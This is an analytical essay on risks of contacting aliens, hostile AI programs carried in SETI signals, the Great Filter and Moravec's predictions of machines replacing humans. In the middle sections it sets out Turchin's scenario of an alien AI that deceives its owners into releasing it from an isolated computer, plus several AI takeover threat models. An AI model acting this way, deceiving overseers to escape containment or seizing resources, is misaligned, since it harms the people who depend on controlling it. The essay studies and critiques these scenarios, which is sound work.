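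He tried to put a number on it. The Arecibo radar cost about $10 million a year to run and spent about 2% of its time transmitting, which comes to $200,000. World income was about $85 trillion, so the world was spending roughly two parts in a billion of its income on those transmissions. If what we spend is a rough guide to what we gain, the radar was a bad bargain if its continued use raised the long-run chance of aliens destroying us by even one in a billion. (The telescope collapsed in December 2020.)

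The calculation shows how small a risk would still be too large to accept, but it doesn't estimate the risk we are running. Nobody has a good way to tell whether the chance is above or below one in a billion. The calculation also applies to greetings, whose benefits are even harder to measure.

### Aliens who would harm us for the good of others

Much of this argument divides aliens into the friendly and the hostile. Baum and colleagues instead sorted possible contacts by whether they would benefit humanity, harm it or leave it about as well off as before, and sorted deliberate harm by the aliens' ethics. A selfish civilisation values only its own members' lives, welfare or other interests, while a universalist one values the same thing equally wherever it occurs. If it values life, for example, it values our lives as much as its own.

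Selfish aliens, the familiar kind, might want to eat or enslave us, although a civilisation that can cross interstellar space has presumably solved its food and labour problems. They might also want to convert us or keep us for amusement. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out to Carl Sagan that we keep sea lions partly because they can balance a ball on their noses. More seriously, they might be expanding as fast as they can sustain and consume Earth's resources on the way. Baum and colleagues think that civilisations which grow exponentially are likely to collapse before they get far, which would make such visitors rarer. But they allow that a civilisation could expand sustainably and still destroy whatever was in its path.

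Universalist aliens might be much safer, but they could still have reasons to harm us. If they want as many lives as possible, they may conclude that they could support more by using our resources themselves. Or they may value civilisations, watch us drive other species to extinction, and decide to destroy us before we spread and do the same on other planets. Baum and colleagues note that a few human environmentalists already argue that ecosystems would do better without people.

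Even if all sufficiently intelligent minds came to hold the same impartial values, those values might favor replacing us, which is a serious problem for anyone who finds moral convergence reassuring. Good's 1970 method of comparing worlds would allow this, because it added up good and bad experiences regardless of who had them. To feel safe, we would need to know that the correct values include some protection for existing people, or that the aliens have no use for what we live on. Whether aliens would have a use for it is a question of physics and economics, which the Extropians debated at length in 1999.

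Aliens might also harm us unintentionally. They could bring a disease or an invasive species, or crush us in the course of some unrelated project. A benevolent civilisation might lose control of an artificial intelligence, which would then pursue whatever goal it had and would probably destroy both us and its makers. The aliens' ethics would not protect us in that case, because they would no longer be in control.

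Baum and colleagues gave no probabilities, and they warned that the large number of harmful scenarios on their list doesn't make harm likely. They still used the scenarios to give practical advice. They recommended leaving human biology out of messages to aliens, because a hostile reader could use it to design a weapon, though the Arecibo message had already included DNA. They also suggested reducing greenhouse gas emissions, in case aliens are observing our atmosphere and disapprove of the changes, but acknowledged that there may be much stronger reasons to do so.

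### Whether research could settle the question

Seven years later one of the three returned to the problem alone. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, wrote the value of sending a message as

U = pM − C

where p is the probability that aliens detect it, M is the average value to us of their response, and C is the cost of transmitting. The dispute is about whether M is positive or negative. He argued that nothing short of actually finding aliens can tell us, and claimed to prove this by connecting the question to the halting problem.

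The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. Haqq-Misra imagines a machine that takes in all our evidence and tries to determine whether contact would be good or bad, and a second machine that stops only if the first reaches a decision. He says that determining whether the second machine stops is a case of the halting problem, and that the question of whether contact would be good or bad is therefore undecidable.

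This doesn't follow, because any question can be restated as one about whether a program stops. For example, a program could look for a factor of 91 and stop once it has determined whether 91 is prime. Whether it stops is a case of the halting problem, but anyone can work out that 91 is 7 times 13. To prove a problem undecidable, one has to show that a method for solving it would also solve the halting problem for every program, and Haqq-Misra doesn't show this.

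Haqq-Misra's practical point doesn't depend on the proof, and he tells readers who find it obvious to skip the mathematics. Astronomy is unlikely to reveal the intentions of aliens we have never met. But evidence can change a probability without settling a question. If physicists showed that interstellar travel was impractical, or that nearby civilisations could easily detect our radar, it would be reasonable to worry less about sending messages. So he goes too far when he says that a wish to learn more first can't justify a moratorium.

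He describes three policies, which he distinguishes by what they assume about M.

| Policy | Assumption about the response | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | Harmful on average | Don't send unless a search has found someone |
| Assumed benevolence | Beneficial on average | Send when the benefit justifies the cost |
| Preliminary neutrality | Zero on average | Let those who will pay for it send; stop for a global discussion once anyone finds aliens |

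Preliminary neutrality is his own proposal. Not knowing the sign of M is different from thinking that M is zero, so neutrality is not the modest choice it sounds like for people who don't know what to expect. Suppose that good and bad contact are equally likely, that good contact would make the human future 10% better, and that bad contact would end it. The average is then a loss of 45% of the future's value. Good contact would have to be ten times as likely as bad for the average to be zero. Someone who expects aliens to offer much larger gains would get a different answer, but zero is also a specific guess.

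The dispute remains unresolved, and its arguments have changed little. About half a century after the Arecibo message, Mounk still opposed transmission and Vakoch, by then president of METI International, still supported it. Searches had covered a few tens of thousands of stars and found nothing. Vakoch had added a psychological argument, that people overrate the danger because they judge actions more harshly than inaction, fear losses more than they value gains, and remember Hollywood invasions. He also mentioned that "Please help" was one of the strongest messages in a survey asking people around the world what they would tell another civilisation.

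Mounk answered that a person with enough to eat who refuses an unfamiliar berry isn't biased. He seems right, because experiments on loss aversion typically involve small sums that people can afford to lose, and they don't show that it is irrational to refuse a bet that could kill everyone. Vakoch's best reply is that humanity may already be in danger, in which case silence is also risky because we might be turning down help we need.

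### A message that builds its own machine

Another concern is what a message we receive might contain. Alexei Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* begins its history of the idea with *A for Andromeda*, a television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot that the BBC broadcast in 1961. In the serial, astronomers pick up a signal containing the design of a computer and a program to run on it. The machine produces the genetic code for a living woman, and with her help it designs new military technology. People are suspicious, but their desire for the technology outweighs their suspicion. Eventually the main characters realise that the computer is hostile and destroy it.

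The aliens in this story don't have to come to Earth or even know that it exists, because the people who receive the signal do all the work. By Turchin's account, Moravec generalised this in *Mind Children* (1988). A program from space promises its new owners great opportunities, deceives them, copies itself by the million and destroys its owners. Then, like a virus using a host, it uses their planet's resources to send more copies to other worlds.

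Richard Carrigan, a physicist, first feared that a signal might infect the home computers on which millions of volunteers were analysing radio data for the SETI@home project. Programmers told him that computers keep data apart from programs, and that nobody could break into a system whose code they had never seen. In a later paper, from 2006, he asked whether signals needed decontamination before anyone handled them. He gave more weight there to the possibility that a signal would lure people into building a dangerous device, but he did not give up the idea of direct infection.

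Turchin set out the most detailed version, in fifteen steps. The sender attracts attention with a beacon, such as a star made to blink by opening and closing enormous shutters around it. A radio source then transmits a stream of ones and zeros, with regular markers that show how to arrange them into pictures. The pictures show electronic components beside their symbols, then circuit diagrams made from those symbols, then the design of a very simple computer. The transmission ends with a program for that computer. Any modern computer can imitate the machine and run the program much faster, so nobody has to build it.

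The program is an AI, and the message includes a reason to run it, which might be a promise of cures for disease, power over rivals, or protection from another alien threat. Once running, the AI frees itself from human control and finally turns the solar system into another transmitter.

This could happen only if someone is sending such programs and people run one without first discovering what it does. Turchin points out that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender must close all of them, so finding a mistake in his fifteen steps would not prove that listening is safe. That is true, but it doesn't show that an attack is likely. Turchin does not propose banning SETI, and he acknowledges that a message could also save us.

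### Whether anyone would send it

Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, ranks the danger of receiving a hostile program far above that of sending messages, which he calls minuscule. He thinks most messages in space should be hostile programs, for the same reason that most email is spam. A program that turns every planet it captures into a transmitter would soon account for most transmitters. If this is right, we should distrust any message containing a program even if most civilisations are kind, though the argument gives no evidence about whether such a message exists.

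The plan also makes sense only if the sender's ships are slow. Suppose a civilisation starts broadcasting and expanding at the same time. Its signals fill a growing sphere, and its ships fill a smaller sphere inside it. The shell between the two surfaces contains the planets that the signals have reached but the ships have not. If the ships travel at half the speed of light, this shell makes up 87.5% of the volume that the signals have reached. At 90% of the speed of light it makes up 27%, and at 99% only 3%. Turchin accepts this condition and says the attack is for aliens whose ships are substantially slower than light.

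A sender that wanted to be found should be easy to find. Brin considers the absence of bright, helpful beacons the one firm negative result from SETI, and that absence counts equally against treacherous ones. A defender of the argument can say that the message is faint on purpose. If people had found it in 1932, when radio astronomy began, they would have had decades to study it before they had a computer that could run it. A sender might therefore prefer a signal that only a civilisation with computers would notice. This is possible, but it explains away the best evidence against the argument, so we should be more cautious about accepting this defence.

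Another problem with the fifteen steps is that Turchin places the radio source that carries the program nearer to Earth than the blinking star. A sender that could put a transmitter that close could perhaps have put the AI there too, and would then not have needed to persuade us.

### Whether anyone would run it

Some critics doubt that an alien message could convey a working program. People who learn a foreign language share bodies and surroundings with its speakers and can point at things, whereas a radio signal is only a series of pulses. A few errors in transmission might also ruin a program. Turchin answers that the sender can repeat everything until the errors are gone, and that anyone with a radio telescope already knows what a circuit is. This seems plausible for a simple computer, because the sender only needs to explain a small set of rules to recipients who are trying hard to work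 them out.

The program's size is a better objection. Turchin guessed that the starting program might take up only hundreds of kilobytes, and compared it to the part of the human genome that builds a brain, which he put at 15 megabytes or less. But a genome builds a brain only with the help of a mother's body, and the brain then needs years of experience. The most capable AI systems so far are vastly larger than Turchin's estimate and need enormous amounts of computing. Carrigan thought that sending gigabytes between stars would be easy, so length alone doesn't rule out an attack. But if the program needs a large data centre, only a few organisations could run it, and they would be easier to restrain than everybody with a laptop.

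Turchin thinks the number of people who would have the message matters more than the bait. If Americans received it, declared it dangerous and asked others to leave it alone, other countries would suspect them of keeping an advantage for themselves. Those countries would point their own telescopes at the same spot and receive the same message. If someone posted it on the internet, thousands of people could try it, some out of curiosity. The SETI community's rules favour publishing a confirmed discovery openly, which is good scientific practice in almost every other case but would give more people access to a dangerous message.

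In 1966, Cade had expected the same kind of race between governments. Secrecy might slow the race, but anyone with a good enough telescope could find the signal again once they knew where to look.

### Whether anyone could check it first

Reading a program in an alien message is much safer than running it. As long as people treat the message as data, the sender can harm them only by exploiting a flaw in computers it has never seen, or by persuading them of something. So the obvious precaution is to study the program and not run it until they understand it.

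The halting problem is relevant here. Turing's result extends to most interesting questions about what programs do, so no general procedure can sort all programs into the safe and the dangerous. People can still check particular programs, and engineers quite often prove useful things about software, especially software written to be easy to check. But a hostile sender would make its program hard to check, and would have had as long as it liked to make it look harmless. Turchin cites Carrigan's paper and a 2018 paper by Michael Hippke and John Learned to support the view that merely listening can be dangerous.

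People could respond by accepting only what they can verify for themselves. A mathematical proof is the best case, since its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. A cure for a disease is harder to verify, because tests show only what the drug does in those tests, and a powerful new energy source might behave unexpectedly at full scale. An AI is about the worst case, because its value lies in doing things its users couldn't work out, so they can't verify it by predicting everything it will do.

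People could run the alien AI on an isolated computer, and Turchin expects that they would. But he thinks it would deceive them into releasing it, as an adult can deceive a child. In one of his examples, the AI offers its owner immortality and asks for a biology laboratory for the research. The owner agrees voluntarily, because the AI can't deliver what it promised while it is isolated. It then uses the laboratory to make organisms that it controls.

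### An AI with an unknown designer

Once the program is running, it poses much the same problem as Good's ultraintelligent machine. Even if the program told people how to control it, they would have no grounds for believing the explanation.

The alien case is harder because people who build an AI know something about how they trained it. They can also study weaker versions first, change one thing at a time, and start again. A program from another star would arrive finished, with a purpose its recipients didn't choose. They couldn't question its designer, who may have built it specifically to defeat inspection.

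The danger from an alien program is easier to avoid in one way, because people would have a strong reason to be suspicious from the start and could leave the program alone. That helps if everyone who has a copy agrees. The characters in *A for Andromeda* had the same choice, but they ran the machine because they wanted what it offered.

Learning that the senders were kind would not be enough either. Baum and colleagues describe a benevolent civilisation that loses control of its own AI, and such a civilisation might sincerely recommend the program to others before discovering its mistake. We would have to know both what the senders wanted and whether they had succeeded in designing their AI to pursue it.

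## What an empty-looking galaxy says about advanced minds

A civilisation could spread without persuading strangers to run its software, by sending out machines that mine an asteroid, build copies of themselves and launch the copies towards other stars. Writers call these von Neumann machines, after von Neumann's work on automata. If anyone in our galaxy had launched one a few million years ago, and its copies had kept copying themselves, they should have reached us by now. Nobody has found any. Perhaps we are alone, or perhaps advanced minds don't want much. Or perhaps something kills civilisations before they can build such machines, and some writers have suggested that AI does this.

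### Tipler's machines

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that if other civilisations existed, some of them would have colonised Earth, and none has. The physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1980) by replacing Hart's colonists with self-reproducing machines, which don't have to survive a voyage of thousands of years or want to leave home.

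He assumed that each machine would be about as intelligent as a person, and said experts expected people to build one within a century. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he estimated that such machines, with rockets like ours, could explore or colonise the galaxy in under 300 million years, a little over 2% of its age. The first machine would cost less than running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years, as SETI researchers had proposed, so anyone who could afford the beacon could afford to send a machine instead.

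Tipler's 300 million years may be far too long. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, thought that self-reproducing probes weighing less than a kilogram might be possible within a few centuries. If the first weighs one kilogram, the total mass doubles each time every machine makes one copy of itself.

| Doublings | What the machines amount to |
|---|---|
| 37 | One for each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars |
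| 83 | More mass than the Earth |
| 101 | More mass than the Sun |
| 137 | More mass than all the galaxy's stars and gas |

At one doubling a year, they would use up the galaxy in 137 years. This is impossible, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross it. Travel would therefore hold the machines back much more than copying would. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate of 500,000 years for probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light. Even if each doubling took 10,000 years, 137 of them would take only 1.4 million years, or about a hundredth of one percent of the galaxy's age. (Most of that mass is in stars, which would be very hard to mine, so the last row is a limit and not a forecast.)

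In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* (1983), Robert Freitas argued that people had searched too little of the Solar System to treat the absence of visitors as evidence. He was right about machines that arrive, make a few copies and stop. If a one-kilogram machine and its copies doubled in number 37 times, there would be roughly one for every star in the galaxy. Together they would weigh as much as a block of rock 370 metres on each side, and the Solar System's share would be one kilogram. But if machines had kept copying themselves here for a million years, we would not need a search to find out, because there would be no asteroids left and probably no Earth.

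### Whether a prudent civilisation would build them

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. They had already modelled colonisation as a slow spread, which Drake (1985) compares to the diffusion of a gas. In a passage of the reply that Hanson quotes, they argued that civilisations at our stage either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose their territorial and aggressive habits, and that the survivors would be those "least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism".

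Later accounts credit them with a better argument, that a prudent civilisation would refuse to build the machines and would destroy any it found, because they might consume everything, including their makers' own world. Before their reply, Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982) had already reported on letters to *Physics Today* from readers who doubted that anyone intelligent would build such machines, because they might turn on their makers. This was a warning about artificial minds, although the people giving it wanted to show that aliens might exist.

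This explanation of the silence works only if nearly everyone is prudent, because the most reckless group decides for everybody, as with sending messages to aliens. A police force that destroyed other people's machines would solve this, but it would have to operate around every star where someone might build one, and the obvious way to do that is with self-reproducing machines.

Hanson was also unconvinced that survivors must have lost their taste for expansion. He knew of no evidence that peaceful societies expand less, after accounting for the fact that powerful groups tend to both fight and colonise more. He did not think intelligent beings could escape selection by choosing new purposes, either. He wrote that crabgrass has no purpose in spreading, yet we end up with the plants that spread.

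### The Great Filter

Hanson connected the lack of any sign of aliens to our own prospects. He listed nine steps from a suitable star to an explosion of colonisation, including reproducing molecules, single cells, sex, tool-using animals and where we are now. None of the about a billion trillion stars in the part of the universe we can see seems to have produced that explosion early enough for us to notice, so at least one step must be extremely unlikely. Hanson called whatever makes the whole path so unlikely the Great Filter.

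Biologists have plausible explanations of why the early steps were not especially hard, and technological optimists have equally plausible reasons to expect our descendants to spread, but they can't all be right. If the filter is behind us, we are very lucky to be here and may have a great future, but if it is ahead, something stops almost every civilization that gets this far.

Naudé gives a compact version, taken from Verendel and Häggström. Let N be the number of planets where life could start, p the chance that one of them produces a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to colonise its galaxy. The expected number of colonising civilisations is

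N × p × q

If N is 10²¹ and we expect no more than about one coloniser, p × q can be at most 10⁻²¹. If p alone is that small, q can have any value, even close to 1. But if civilisations like ours arise on one suitable planet in a million, q can be at most one in a thousand trillion. This is why Hanson thought a signal from aliens would be bad news, and why Bostrom hoped in 2008 that the search for life on Mars and elsewhere would find nothing. Each discovery of life would make some early step look easier and leave more of the filter ahead of us.

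We can't judge how hard the past steps were simply from how long they took. Hanson gave the example of five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the person will almost always fail. In the rare cases where they succeed, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, and the hundred-hour lock therefore looks no harder than the ten-hour one. Similarly, Earth had a limited time to produce us, and we see only a case that succeeded.

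Hanson guessed that about nine past steps were hard in this sense. Adding a suitable planet and our own survival makes eleven, and an average chance of one in a hundred at each would give a combined chance of 10⁻²², low enough to explain the silence. He thought biology probably accounted for most of the silence. His worked example still gave humanity only a 1% chance of avoiding early self-destruction or a permanent ban on colonisation, but he chose that figure to make the total work, not as a forecast.

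Even if AI killed 99 of every 100 civilisations that developed it, that would explain only two of the filter's 21 factors of ten. Hanson made much the same point about nuclear war, arguing that most of the filter would remain even if only one world in a million avoided such a war. The silence is therefore poor evidence about whether AI kills 1% or 99% of the civilisations that develop it. AI could be the main explanation only if it stopped virtually every civilisation that reached it.

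### Bradbury and Yudkowsky, September 1999

On the Extropians list, Robert Bradbury argued that advanced civilisations turn into "M-Brains", computers that surround a star and run on its light. He thought it would be hard to stop short of this. In July 1999 he repeated Freeman Dyson's calculation that at 1% growth a year we would be using the Sun's entire output in about 3,000 years, and he invited anyone who thought progress could be halted to try stopping the electronics industry.

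He saw one objection, that virtually every civilisation might fail on the way. This would take a disaster that left nobody to rebuild and try again. Bradbury added later the same day that a civilisation might stop voluntarily if it had hard evidence that the climb was "almost uniformly fatal". He did not find this comforting, because he would have bet on humanity making the climb.

On 1 September Bradbury proposed that superintelligences might conclude that existence was pointless once their survival was guaranteed, and take themselves apart. This would explain why we still see stars. Yudkowsky replied, "You don't have to be a Power to colonize the Universe." The next day he answered a message in which Bradbury had listed four possible conclusions from the silence:

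- Life very rarely starts and evolves into a technological civilisation.
- Superintelligences become benevolent, protective, indifferent or inactive.
- We happen to live at an unusual moment, before superintelligences have used up the available power sources.
- The path to superintelligence is always fatal.

Yudkowsky asked why the aliens were not here already. He argued that a civilisation with nanotechnology but no superintelligence could spread through its galaxy and run out of stars in less than a million years. "Don't tell me they *all* had Singularities," he wrote, reasoning that some species, perhaps hive minds, would have the temperament and discipline to avoid one.

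His question is a good objection to the second and fourth explanations, which concern only civilisations that go on to build superintelligences, because any that abstained could still colonise. It doesn't count against the first, because if hardly any civilisations get as far as we have, we shouldn't expect to see colonisers. Bradbury could have defended the fatal path by repeating his argument from July, which was that nobody is able to stop. A civilisation may also be unable to do what Yudkowsky described without advanced AI, since Tipler's probes needed human-level minds to run them. But Hanson thought that slow, self-sufficient ships were nearly feasible with existing technology, if we were rich enough to build them. With such ships, a few species that abstained from building superintelligences could colonise the galaxy, given plenty of time.

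### Why a murderous AI would be visible

An AI that killed its makers would outlast them. From another star, the society of machines that Good imagined outliving us would look as inhabited as any other. If such an AI wanted more matter and energy, it would expand and become one of the colonisers whose absence we are trying to explain. Hanson had expected the colonists to be machine intelligences anyway. In his terms, a planet whose AI destroys the inhabitants and then fills the galaxy has passed through the filter.

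In *The Extinction Challenge*, posted that July, Brown (1999) challenged anyone to name a disaster that could completely wipe out a species with self-sustaining colonies around several stars. To give the disasters a "sporting chance", he pretended that nanotechnology and sentient AI did not exist, treating them as things that would help the colonists survive. Yet a hostile AI is one of the few dangers that could follow colonists from star to star, and any AI that did so would itself be spreading through the galaxy.

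Yudkowsky used the point as reassurance in January 2000, in a message that Bradbury quotes. If superintelligences were so hungry, he asked, "why didn't the first sentient species to transcend eat the Universe?" This is a reason to doubt that superintelligences are both common and hungry, but it doesn't show which of the two is false. If nobody within reach has ever built one, the sky would look the same however hungry they tend to be. We don't see friendly superintelligences expanding either, so the empty-looking sky is little evidence about whether ours would be friendly.

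An AI might kill its makers and then stay quiet because it could start a war or design a plague but couldn't keep the power stations running afterwards. That is plausible for a fairly limited machine, but it is then one more way for a civilisation to destroy itself, and it would have to happen almost everywhere to explain an empty-looking galaxy. A capable AI might also shut itself down. Yudkowsky told Bradbury that he had deliberately included such a collapse in his own AI design, in case the AI found that existence was meaningless. An AI without this feature would have to shut itself down by accident, which instrumental convergence makes unlikely.

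In January 2000, Bradbury answered with an argument from Freitas that advanced moral beings would want as much information in the universe as possible. They would leave living planets alone, because they could not show that they would make better use of the material. A few old civilisations with this view could police the rest. Davis (2000) thought self-interest would be enough to restrain colonisers, because anyone who met a wave of colonising machines would see it as an assault, and even the first civilisation to set out would not know that it was first. Such caution might protect inhabited planets, but it is much harder to see why it would protect billions of empty ones, and a reckless AI might not be cautious at all.

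Advanced minds may also have little to gain from expanding. Bradbury argued in July 2000 that anyone who left for another star would be exiled from a fast-changing economy at home. Hanson had answered an earlier version of this argument in September 1999. He pointed out that people have children they can't control, and that if even some beings were willing to found colonies on the same terms, evolution would favour those who expanded. He compared the idea that advanced beings would abandon whole regions of the galaxy for minor reasons to saying that nobody lives in Indonesia because it is too humid. When someone suggested that civilisations turn inward and build ever smaller technology, Leitl similarly replied that this would have to happen in the same way to all of them.

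I find Hanson and Leitl's side of this much stronger.

 Each explanation that relies on motive has to hold for every expanding AI that ever existed near us, while theirs needs only one exception.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson returned to the problem with three co-authors in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They began by asking why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If life must pass several hard steps, the chance that a planet has produced a civilisation rises steeply with time. With six steps, doubling the time makes a civilisation about 64 times as likely. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future.

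The paper argues that later civilisations won't get the chance to arise, because "grabby" civilisations, which expand and change whatever they occupy, will already have taken the planets. We should therefore not be surprised to be early.

The same reasoning explains why we don't see grabby civilisations. If they grew slowly, many young civilisations would see them as patches in the sky larger than the full moon. We see no such patches, so Hanson and his co-authors infer that grabby civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light. Their light then arrives only shortly before they do, by cosmic standards, and most places from which they could be seen are already occupied. Naudé gives Hanson's estimate that we might meet a grabby civilisation in about 500 million years. This assumes that we would recognise an occupied region if we saw one, which Hanson and his co-authors admit is uncertain.

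The model applies equally whether the expanding civilisation consists of the original species or of a machine that killed it. This weakens Yudkowsky's reassurance from 2000, because expanding superintelligences could already hold much of the universe without our having seen any. The model doesn't make AI a better candidate for the filter, since a hostile AI that expands is as grabby as any other expanding civilisation.

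### AI as the filter in recent work

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett argued in 2024 that AI could be the Great Filter. He proposed that superintelligence arrives before a civilisation can establish itself securely on several planets, so technological civilisations typically last less than 200 years. With lifetimes that short, few would be transmitting at any one time, so it would not be surprising that SETI has heard nothing. He called for regulating AI quickly and settling other planets.

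If civilisations are short-lived, that explains a lack of radio signals much better than a lack of colonisers. Suppose one new civilisation appears in the galaxy every century and lasts 200 years. Only about two would exist at once, and we could easily miss both. But ten million would have arisen in the past billion years, and the explanation requires that none of them, and none of their AIs, left behind a single machine that kept spreading. Settling other planets is also a doubtful defence because an AI could follow, a possibility that Brown's challenge left out.

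Naudé, an economist, also suggests that superintelligence may be a technology that every civilisation discovers and none survives. In the same paper, he expects a superintelligence to become a "Galactic AI" that colonises its galaxy and perhaps the universe. These can't both be the usual outcome if the galaxy is as empty as it looks. He notes a suggestion that advanced AIs might compress their messages until they look like noise to us, but it would be much harder to hide their use of a galaxy's energy.

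His main concern is an AI built by aliens. He borrows the Dark Forest hypothesis from Cixin Liu's novel, in which every civilisation hides because any other might destroy it, and models it as a game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and a neighbour that hears us chooses whether to reply, stay silent or strike. Striking benefits the neighbour by removing a possible future threat, while replying gains it nothing, so it strikes, and Earth should therefore keep quiet.

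The conclusion follows, but it depends entirely on the game's payoffs. Friendly contact is worth nothing to either side, and an attack carries no penalty for the attacker. Naudé says that a strike might reveal the attacker's position to others, yet he leaves that risk out of the game. If the expected harm from exposure were larger than the gain from attacking, the neighbour would do better to stay silent. He also concedes that AIs, which did not evolve as we did, might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another.

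Naudé concludes that developing AI faster may be a wise precaution, because we might need it to defend ourselves against alien AI. But by the estimate he cites, an expanding civilisation is about 500 million years away, so a century spent making our own AI safer would take up one five-millionth of that time. A hidden neighbour could strike sooner, but then he would need evidence that there is one and a reason to think that an AI built in a hurry would protect us from it.

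## Moravec and Vinge on machines that surpass humanity

Naudé advised hurrying with AI because something worse may be coming. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued much the same 35 years earlier in *Mind Children* (1988).

*AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces a passage in which Moravec admits that intelligent machines threaten our existence. Even machines only as clever as people would have "enormous advantages in competitive situations". He still thinks we have very little choice about building them if our culture is to survive, because sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth, the Sun will expand or somebody will invade from the stars. A bigger and more competent culture can cope with bigger dangers, which come less often, so he concludes that a culture that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever".

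The mathematics is sound. Suppose a culture has a 10% chance of destruction each century. If the risk never changes, the culture has only a 0.5% chance of lasting 5,000 years and is sure to perish eventually. If growth halves the risk every century, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%. But the risk has to fall quickly, because if it falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original level in successive centuries, the culture will still perish eventually.

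This argument supports wanting a growing culture, but it gives little reason to hurry. Like Naudé's expanding aliens, the death of the Sun and the next very large asteroid are probably too far off for a century's delay to matter much. A virus could come much sooner, though people might deal with it without building machines that replace humanity. The machines are also a risk themselves, and a 10% chance that they kill everyone in the century they arrive would outweigh the risk from asteroids over a great many centuries. Moravec could leave that risk out because he was concerned with the survival of "our culture", which he thought machines could carry on without us.

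### The prediction that machines will replace us

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argued that people have two kinds of heredity, one carried by DNA and the other passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. The cultural kind changes much faster and depends less and less on human bodies. He expected that it would not need them at all once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves. He wrote in *Mind Children* that our DNA will then "find itself out of a job".

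Moravec expected robots with roughly the brainpower of reptiles by 2010, robots that learn like small mammals by 2020, and robots that reason like people by 2040. To estimate the computing power required, he compared the human retina with computer vision programs that do similar work. This gave a billion calculations a second for the retina, which he scaled up to ten trillion for the whole brain.

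In 1991 Moravec thought industry would move into space and leave the Earth as a nature preserve, so that "meek humans would inherit the earth". By 1995 he was less reassuring. In *Superhumanism*, an interview for *Wired*, Charles Platt asked him what would stop robot-run companies from cheating. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable, and said designing the machines and the laws that govern them would be the most important thing humanity ever does. He then imagined a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its research robots unsupervised in space. They compete, use up the local materials and eventually want the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

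In both versions, the robots start out obedient and don't have to hate anyone to become dangerous. The danger comes from competition among machines that nobody supervises any longer. His claim that this would be painless is much weaker. He reasoned that the machines would be so far beyond us that we wouldn't realize what was happening to us, but machines we can't understand could still kill people slowly or carelessly.

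### Whether descent makes replacement acceptable

Moravec forecast this future but didn't consider it a catastrophe. He told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

Comparing machines to children leaves out most of what makes people content to be succeeded by their children. Children have much the same kind of brain as their parents, so they can enjoy and care about much the same things. They also usually succeed their parents without killing them. Descent alone does little to ensure that successors will do what their ancestors would want. Humans are descended from fish, for example, but do hardly anything a fish would want.

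Moravec also needed to claim that the machines would have values like ours, and he did. The bookseller Blackwell's quotes a line from his later book *Robot* in which he says that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". They plausibly would at first, since people would program and train the first ones. But Moravec also expected fierce competition afterwards, which would favour machines that dropped any value that used up resources. On the Extropians list in May 2000, Hanson picked out a sentence in which Moravec says that long-run survival requires change "in directions not of your own choosing". If he is right, the machines' values will also drift in directions that nobody chose.

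Moravec had a better argument, which doesn't depend on kinship. He asked Platt whether we really want "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and said that machines would have far more interesting stories. If their lives would be richer than ours, that is a reason to value them whoever built them. But by the same reasoning, we should be equally content for interesting aliens to replace us. The argument also doesn't justify killing the people who are already here.

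It also requires that the machines experience something. The mathematician Roger Penrose made this point in his February 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He described the philosopher John Searle's view that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. If Searle is right and Moravec's robots take over, insentient machines will rule the planet, which is the zombie world that Good had valued at zero. Penrose thought that computers would never genuinely understand anything and would therefore remain subservient. Their subservience doesn't follow unless gaining power requires understanding in his sense, and on Searle's view it doesn't.

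Moravec offered one more consolation, that future minds would be curious about their origins and would recreate us in simulation. Penrose called the idea that computers could work out the past in such detail "a total misconception". Even if they could, this consolation would also depend on the machines' values, because we would have to trust them to recreate us kindly. Moravec wrote elsewhere that some recreations would be accurate and others "artistically enhanced", depending on the purposes of the mind that made them.

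### Turning matter into computation

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, also gives a reason for machines to want the matter in our bodies. As robots spread through space, less unclaimed territory remains, so to get ahead they must make better use of the matter they already have, and the best use is computing. He expected the inhabited part of the universe to end up as one vast computer in which every bit of activity is a meaningful calculation.

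Moravec assumed that a hundred atoms could store one bit, and that a simulated person with a body and surroundings would need 10¹⁸ bits. The Solar System has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, enough to store 10³⁰ simulated cities of a million people each. At that rate, the atoms in one human body could store about 70 million simulated people. An artificial mind could use less storage, because it would not need a simulated body to stay sane. Minds that can use matter this efficiently would see leaving the Earth as a nature preserve as extremely wasteful.

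People who moved into the computer would not be safe either. Everyone there would trade work for memory and computing time, and those who earned too little would shrink and disappear. Humans would run slowly and use a lot of these resources because they would need simulated bodies and familiar-looking surroundings. They could compete only by replacing parts of their minds with programs bought from the AIs, until what remained "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

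Moravec's argument is weakest on ownership. If people owned the Solar System and the machines respected property, people could live comfortably on rent however unproductive they were. Moravec's market ruins them only if they start with little, sell what they own or lose it by force, and the essay doesn't explain which of these would happen. It shows that powerful minds could find a use for our matter, but not whether they would take it.

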